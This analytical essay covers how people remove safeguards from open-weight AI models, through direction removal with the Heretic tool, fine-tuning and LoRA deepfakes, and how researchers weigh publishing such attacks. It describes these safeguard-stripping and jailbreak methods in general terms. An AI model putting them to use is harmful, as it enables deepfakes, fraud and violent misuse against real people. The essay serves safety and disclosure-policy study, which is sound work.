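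Heretic seems to have added to the other methods instead of replacing them. If it accounted for 132 originals in November, people made about 106 in other ways, more than the earlier monthly average for all methods combined. It also brought in new makers, whose number rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. One account used it on 72 model families in 79 days.

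Before Heretic, direction removal was less common than fine-tuning. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated which models on Hugging Face lacked safeguards, using the models' descriptions and the models and data they were built on. They found 11,598 by July 2025. The number of new ones per month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They also gave 55 harmful prompts to 12 models made by each method and to the original models. In the table, a prompt counts as answered if the response contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

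| How people made the model | Number found | Prompts the starting model answered | Prompts the new model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 21% | 78% |
| Removing a refusal direction | 548 | 13% | 68% |
| Merging models | 744 | 62% | 66% |
| Compressing a model | 8,647 | 72% | 68% |

Most of the 11,598 are therefore compressed copies of models that already complied. More than a year after Arditi and colleagues announced their finding, direction removal accounted for only about a quarter of the models that people had made by training or by removing a direction. This share understates the method's popularity by then, because the total includes models made before the announcement. Even so, the timing suggests that the automatic tool, Heretic, changed people's behaviour more than the published finding did. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals used to require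 a working knowledge of a model's internals or a fine-tuning project, but with Heretic it takes one command.

More recent reports also suggest that direction removal is the most common method. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, says Hugging Face had over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. It cites research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism consortium, which found that these models now outnumber those altered in other ways. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, but that figure covers three tags, including "uncensored", which people also use for fine-tuned models. These totals don't measure the same quantity, because each depends on the search terms and on whether compressed copies are counted.

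The share that depends on localization is also uncertain. 10a Labs could not identify the method used for 21% of its originals. Another 17% were labeled as using direction removal but named no tool, so Heretic's share underestimates the whole approach's share. But Heretic's newer default method doesn't look for a refusal direction, so some of its models may depend little on the original finding.

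### What people download and build on

People often use models that someone else altered, and they may not care which method that person chose. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for programs that run on altered language models, and found 1,643. One family of models powered 30% of them. The company doesn't attribute that family to Heretic, and it says one version was made with both fine-tuning and direction removal. It thinks the family is popular mainly because a widely used registry lets people install it with one command.

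New programs of this kind increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. If a shortage of altered models had been holding developers back, we would expect growth to accelerate again after November. The data end too soon to rule out a second acceleration, but so far convenience seems to explain the growth better than the number of models does.

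Some misusers have avoided having to remove safeguards by choosing a model released without them. Lin and colleagues cite reports that an early open model of this kind powered malicious services advertised on underground forums.

Such models also distort the download figures. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of that, and seven of them are general-purpose releases, such as Mistral 7B, that people download for many reasons. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, instead searched for labels such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 models with a combined 43.1 million downloads. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million by itself. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so even the smaller total probably includes some models whose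 makers were not trying to remove refusals.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish figures per person, and a program that starts on a fresh rented computer each day may download the same model every time. A single download can also supply a website with thousands of customers.

### Sexual images of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied variants of image generators on the main site where people share them. They found 34,439 that the makers had tagged "celebrity", with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. The tag is misleading, since one of the subjects had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 variants depicting real people that they examined more closely, 96% were of women.

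At least 80% of the "celebrity" variants were made with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small set of new parameters and leaving the original weights unchanged. Some makers said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person, and one online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. A private individual is unlikely to appear in a generator's training data often enough for the model to draw a likeness, so fine-tuning is necessary whether or not the model has safeguards. Erasing nudity from the model could make the resulting images less harmful, but erasing the names of famous people would not protect a private individual whose pictures an acquaintance has collected.

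It is hard to say how many of these variants serve to produce sexual images. The makers tagged 14.5% of them "sexy", but tagged only 77 variants "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). The site prohibits sexual images of real people, so makers have reason to avoid explicit tags. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they worked only from names, tags and descriptions.

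Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that most of the harm came from a few open-weight base models whose developers had trained them on web data that included pornography. Their main example is the first Stable Diffusion, which had an image filter that users could simply switch off. They see the same pattern in video. On the site that Hawkins and colleagues studied and in an archive of that site, one family of open-weight models accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual video models, compared with 41% of the results for other video models.

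Child-protection bodies report a steep rise in AI-generated abuse material, though their figures don't show how people made it. Kamachee and colleagues cite the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those reports also cover other forms of exploitation, such as guides to grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding more than 260 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024 (a rise of 26,362%), which implies that it found very few in 2024.

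Added training and unrestricted base models are enough to explain the misuse that both studies describe, which is good evidence that the misuse didn't require interpretability. It is much weaker evidence about what misusers would do if developers commonly erased concepts from their models, because the first Stable Diffusion had no erased concepts for users to restore.

### When the unerased original is available

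Anyone who can download the original generator has little reason to attack a copy that has had a concept erased, because the original can already generate that concept. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, people were downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Withdrawing the original model after it has been copied may not help much. For language models, 10a Labs found that three accounts had published 52% of all the compressed copies. One of these accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that the models are still available as copies elsewhere.

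If a developer erases a concept before releasing any version of a model, an attacker has to choose between the erased model and an older or weaker one that still has the concept. An old model may be a poor substitute, because people who make deepfakes seem to want the newest generator. When Flux came out in August 2024 with better pictures and easier customisation, the number of new "celebrity" variants jumped. By December, 44.3% of the LoRA variants of Flux that Hawkins and colleagues examined on the site depicted real people. If Flux had been the only generator of its quality and its developer had erased nudity before release, some of the people making these variants would probably have looked for a way to restore it. Many of them already knew how to fine-tune, and fine-tuning restored erased objects within minutes in the laboratory.

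Filtering the training data also means that no version of the model ever learns the concept, so an attacker has no original to go back to and nothing to locate in the model. The closest real example is OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, a few months before Stable Diffusion. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of its training data, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model at scale to make intimate images of particular people. But OpenAI also kept the weights private, filtered prompts and pictures, and suspended suspicious users, so it is unclear how much the data filtering contributed.

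When a company keeps its generator private, attackers cannot get the original model, but they also lack the access that localization requires. Localization is therefore most likely to matter when a developer erased a concept before the first release and published the weights, and no competing generator of similar quality is available without the erasure. Even then, it would matter only if it worked better than fine-tuning.

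### Who uses altered models, and for what

When people run models on their own computers, developers receive no record of the use, so evidence of misuse is largely anecdotal. WYSU reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted a model's help with scam calls. The exchange is direct evidence that someone suggested an interpretability-based tool for a crime, but not that the user tried the tool or that it made the crime possible.

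Larger studies disagree about how much of the activity is malicious. 10a Labs classified 25% of the GitHub programs as explicitly malicious, while Lin and colleagues put only 14 of their 229 (6%) in that category and considered most of the rest benign. The studies used different definitions and methods. 10a Labs counted hacking tools, fraud and anything that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, whereas all 14 of Lin and colleagues' cases were for sexual role-play or stories. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by a language model and didn't measure its error rate, while Lin and colleagues had two people review each program. Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums, where one would expect to see criminal demand, and found 32 relevant listings. However, criminals may also make private arrangements or take a model from Hugging Face without telling anyone.

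Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers need realistic attacks to test their defences against, and WYSU quotes an NCITE scientist as saying that police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist plots. Heretic's developer objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone. Download counts don't show whether a user is one of these people or a fraudster, and one person may have several reasons.

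Businesses have started to sell access as well. A start-up named Abliteration offers an altered version of a Chinese open-weight model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The company removes refusals by orthogonalization, the same projection that Arditi and colleagues used, although it says its models still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. 10a Labs describes another company that sells access to several altered models, one of them made with Heretic. Download counts don't include the use of such models on a company's servers. This hardly mattered in October 2025, since Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 available through a large hosting service, but the counts will become less informative if more companies sell access.

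## What to publish and what to withhold

A finding about refusal became a tutorial, then a free program that people can run with one command. At each stage, someone decided what to make public, and each decision helped different people. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for judging whether publishing research will lead to more misuse or less. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and faster progress, so a researcher could expect a paper to increase misuse slightly and still have good reasons to publish it.

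Shevlane and Dafoe's paper followed a dispute about the language model GPT-2. OpenAI held back its larger versions in 2019 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Researchers who favoured openness also borrowed from that field, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that secrecy is a poor defence. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software misled people.

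### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A paper gives attackers little if they can't use its contents, or if they would have worked them out or heard them from other attackers anyway. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others leave most of the work to do. Knowledge about defences can also help attackers, since someone who knows how a detector works can design attacks that evade it.

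Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what researchers release. An insight helps experts who could almost have found it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the description, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training.

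Whether defenders gain from publication depends partly on what they already knew and what they can use. It also depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software vulnerabilities suit publication well by these standards. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

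Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be more like flaws in physical locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can change people's habit of recognising colleagues by their voices. Detecting fakes only partly helps, because attackers can train against a published detector, and checking every call would require surveillance. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

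This reasoning doesn't apply directly to safeguards, because a safeguard is itself software. Whether its weaknesses are like software vulnerabilities or like master keys depends mostly on who controls copies of the safeguard.

### A hosted filter and a downloaded model

Suppose one researcher discovers what a company's content filter misses, and another locates the refusal directions in a popular open-weight model.

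The company can retrain its filter or add another, and every customer immediately has to use the new version. The repair may not last, since filters that read activations have been fragile against attackers who can study them closely, but the company can keep changing the filter. The open-weight model's developer can strengthen refusals only in the next version, and people who want the safeguard gone can keep using the old one.

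Publishing the filter's weakness, however, could do more harm at first than publishing the refusal directions, because attackers may be less able to find it without the paper. Customers of a hosted service can't see the model's activations, and the company can limit how often they try to get past the filter. People who have downloaded the model have everything the researcher had and can also fine-tune it, so publishing the refusal directions probably adds less to what they can do. But nobody can take that addition back, whereas the company can limit the damage from publishing the filter's weakness.

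The timing of publication matters much more for the filter than for a model that people have already downloaded. If the company hears about the gap a month before everyone else, it may close it before the paper helps anyone get past the filter. A month's delay does almost nothing for the downloaded model, unless its developer is about to release another with the same weakness.

The two cases also differ in how much defenders need publication. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies employ many researchers and may well discover a problem themselves. A private warning would give the filter's owner most of the benefit of publication, although other companies with similar filters would not hear about the problem. The defenders of an open-weight model are harder to warn privately. They include small firms that build on the model and officials who must decide how far to trust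 its safeguards, and most of them will hear about a weakness only if someone publishes it.

### Many small steps

Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would exclude two arguments that researchers often use to defend publication: that another group would soon publish the same thing, and that the paper adds little to what is already in print.

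*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* justifies publishing a simpler attack partly on the grounds that fine-tuning attacks were already known. One might object to this argument because of what followed. Each step from that paper to the tutorial and then to Heretic was easy to defend, but together they made the attack available to people with no technical skill.

When deciding whether to publish a new method, it seems too strict to ignore the methods attackers already have. Nobody can withdraw the papers on fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning already defeats a safeguard, a new method of defeating it adds less to what attackers can do. It is more reasonable to ignore papers that others might write in the future, since every group could use that excuse to publish at once.

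The case for publishing is stronger when attackers demonstrably have the material already. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses a jailbreak that gives the model a persona, and names its creator, who publicly takes credit for it. The paper argues in its ethics statement that researchers would gain more from the analysis than attackers, because jailbreaks already circulate freely among people who trade them but are poorly studied elsewhere. This is convincing for the jailbreak itself, but less so for the paper's new idea, a link to research on coercive control between people. The paper acknowledges that this link might make such jailbreaks more effective.

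Warnings also become less useful with repetition. In June 2024, it was useful for governments to learn that an edit requiring little compute could remove a model's refusals. They learn much less from another paper with the same message, but a more convenient tool can still bring in new users.

### Deciding case by case

Hobbhahn and Chan, writing about interpretability research that might make AI more powerful, don't think a single rule can cover the field. They recommend comparing how much a result helps safety with how much it helps capabilities. Results that could greatly advance capabilities should go first to a few trusted people and organisations, and results with little potential to do so should go to everyone. One intermediate option is a specialist forum, which has fewer readers than a conference, but ones more likely to care about safety.

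Some of their advice also applies to safeguards. They warn that nobody can reverse publication and that a few findings probably account for most of the harm and benefit. A researcher who has published five minor results without trouble has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. They also suggest keeping some safety tests private, because developers might train their models to pass the published ones.

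Their ranking of risks is harder to apply. They consider foundational insights the most dangerous and detection methods, such as probes, less so. But a mean difference calculated to detect refusal can also be the direction an attacker subtracts.

Two of the researchers they consulted, Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda, thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better to do something else. This advice is sensible for someone choosing between projects, but less helpful to someone designing a defence, who usually has to attack it first. Coalson and Hong, for instance, disable refusal directions in every round of their training method. People designing defences need to decide which parts of their work to release.

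### What researchers release

Some researchers release nearly everything. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its findings went to the safety teams at OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, before submission. It also provides a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others can check and reproduce the work, but this material makes the attack easy to reuse. The companies were still dealing with the findings when the researchers submitted the paper, so an early warning doesn't guarantee a fix before submission.

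*PAST2HARM* (2026), which describes an attack on systems that handle images as well as text, is more restrictive. Its researchers notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submission, and they hid the sensitive images in the paper or described them abstractly. They offer the full dataset only to vetted safety researchers who sign an agreement. *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds the exact prompts that worked, though researchers who want to repeat the experiments can request them from the author. The author warned no companies, because the general ways of framing a request were already well known. Such arrangements are easy to set up and probably stop casual copying, but replication then depends on someone responding to requests and deciding fairly who counts as a researcher.

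Barez and colleagues recommend giving developers early notice. By itself, this hinders replication little, since it only delays publication. Replication becomes harder if the researchers also leave out details permanently, or if they keep waiting for a fix that the developer never produces.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* has one of the most detailed disclosure policies. The consortium tested eight open-weight models and published overall results, scoring rules and the measured error rates of its automatic judge. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the identities of the individual attacks, partly so that developers couldn't train their models to pass the test. Auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions.

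Withholding prompts and answers makes replication harder, as one of the benchmark's results shows. On average, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The judge may also have made mistakes. Outsiders need to see the prompts and answers to tell which explanation is right.

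The consortium also decided separately for each type of harm how much to release, considering the worst realistic outcome and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results averaged across models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish results for individual models once it can attach reliable margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

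For concept erasure, Shi and colleagues would prioritise releasing their testing procedure, diagnostic tools and overall results. They say researchers should assess the directions that bring a concept back, and the associated model files, before releasing them. They also link to an anonymised version of their code. Since the original Stable Diffusion is public, someone with the code can train the SAEs and recompute the directions. Withholding the finished directions therefore makes attackers and honest researchers do the same extra work. Researchers are more likely to do it, because an attacker can use the original model instead.

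Goodfire, an interpretability company, withheld ready-made directions. Before releasing SAEs for two open-weight Llama models, it removed about 30% of the features from one and 3.5% from the other, though these figures include features that never activated. Most of the harmful features it removed concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. On its page for the larger model, Goodfire invites safety researchers to request the missing features. The company says it doesn't believe releasing SAEs for the leading open models of the time meaningfully affects risk.

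If that is right, removing the features protects people very little, though it is also little burden on the company. Anyone with the Llama weights and enough computing power could train another SAE, and an attacker who only wants to stop refusals can compute a mean difference without an SAE. The removal mainly hurts researchers studying how the model represents crime, because the public version omits some features they need.

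Complete secrecy hinders replication the most, because outsiders can't check anything. Stable Diffusion's first image filter was almost this secret, since people building on the model had no good way to learn the filter's limits until Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered it.

### How much protection comes from withholding code

Researchers often compromise by describing an attack and keeping the code private. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how well this works. It describes a system in which AI agents read a paper about a jailbreak, write a program that carries it out, and check the program against the paper. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, including eight for which they had only the paper's text. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the papers had reported.

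Versions of five attacks made with the original researchers' code had an average success rate of 86.3%, compared with 66.5% for versions made without it. The difference was only about 5 percentage points for two of the attacks but almost 49 for one of the most elaborate. The code mainly supplied small details that the papers had left out.

Withholding code therefore seems to slow people down more when a method is complicated. Fang and colleagues studied only prompt attacks, so their figures don't apply directly to attacks on a model's internals, but the same pattern may hold there. Removing a refusal direction takes very little code, so withholding that code would probably have delayed few people. Withholding the code for SAE-Audit might matter more, because the method has five stages and many settings.

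The protection is likely to weaken further. The agents in this study used models from 2025, and *Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a way to reduce the work again by extracting an attack from a paper and packaging it for a shared testing program, instead of writing new attack code each time. These systems help defenders test models against recent attacks. Fang and colleagues have published their code for that purpose, though they acknowledge that it may also make misuse easier. In terms of the Goldilocks zone, a paper that once helped only programmers may now help people who can't program.

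### A break-even calculation

Suppose 1,000 people want to make a model do something its safeguard forbids (all numbers here are invented). If no method is published, 700 of them succeed in some other way, and publishing one raises the total to 750. Publication also makes possible a defence that would prevent 200 of those 750 successes if every model had it.

If a is the share of models that adopt the defence, the number of successes after publication is 750 − 200a. Publication reduces misuse only if

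750 − 200a < 700, which means a > 50/200 = 25%

The threshold is the number of successes that publication adds divided by the number the defence could prevent. If only 100 people would have succeeded without the method, publication adds 650 successes, and even universal adoption of the defence prevents only 200.

| Share of models with the defence | Successes after publication | Change if 700 would have succeeded anyway | Change if 100 would have succeeded anyway |
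|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 750 | +50 | +650 |
| 25% | 700 | 0 | +600 |
| 50% | 650 | −50 | +550 |
| 100% | 550 | −150 | +450 |

The result depends on a few assumptions. If attackers adapt and the defence can prevent only 100 successes, the threshold in the first case doubles to 50%. If it can prevent only 40, even full adoption is not enough. Developers might also have discovered the defence themselves. If a fifth of models would have had it anyway, preventing 40 of the 700 successes, publication has to raise adoption above 45% to reduce misuse.

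Delay also matters, because attackers can start at once. If nobody adopts the defence for six months and 40% of models have it for the next six, average adoption over the year is 20%, which is too low for publication to reduce misuse overall. After another six months at 40%, the average reaches about 27%, which is high enough. Warning developers early can shorten the period in which only attackers benefit.

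The example also assumes that people can't switch models. If they can all move to an equally good model that lacks the defence, the defence prevents nothing, even if most developers have adopted it. This is a serious problem for open-weight models and a smaller one for a hosted service whose model has no good substitute.

### Which of these numbers the evidence supports

The evidence is best on whether people can succeed without the published method. Fine-tuning is a cheap and effective way to remove refusals, and people who lack the skill can often download a model that someone else has altered. For refusals in open-weight models, the baseline therefore looks more like 700 than 100, but this is still a guess because the fine-tuning experiments measure what competent researchers can do, not what share of would-be misusers would succeed. For hosted filters, there isn't even a good laboratory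 estimate.

The number of additional successes is less certain. Dombrowski and colleagues' comparison of direction removal with fine-tuning doesn't measure it, because they scored only models' answers. Heretic led new people to make altered models, but nobody knows how many of them intended harm or how many harmful users would have given up without it.

Nobody has tested INSEP or the decoy directions against fine-tuning, so how many successful attacks a defence could prevent on downloaded models is almost unknown. If most attackers switched to fine-tuning, a defence that seemed able to prevent 200 successful attacks might prevent only 20. Adoption of these defences may be close to zero.

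With adoption that low, publishing another way to remove refusals from open-weight models probably increases misuse, though perhaps only slightly. A paper can still be worth publishing if it corrects a false belief about a safeguard, especially a belief that might lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The explanation and the overall results are usually enough to correct it. Finished directions, altered models and one-command tools add much less, and they are the parts most likely to help people who couldn't have carried out the attack themselves.
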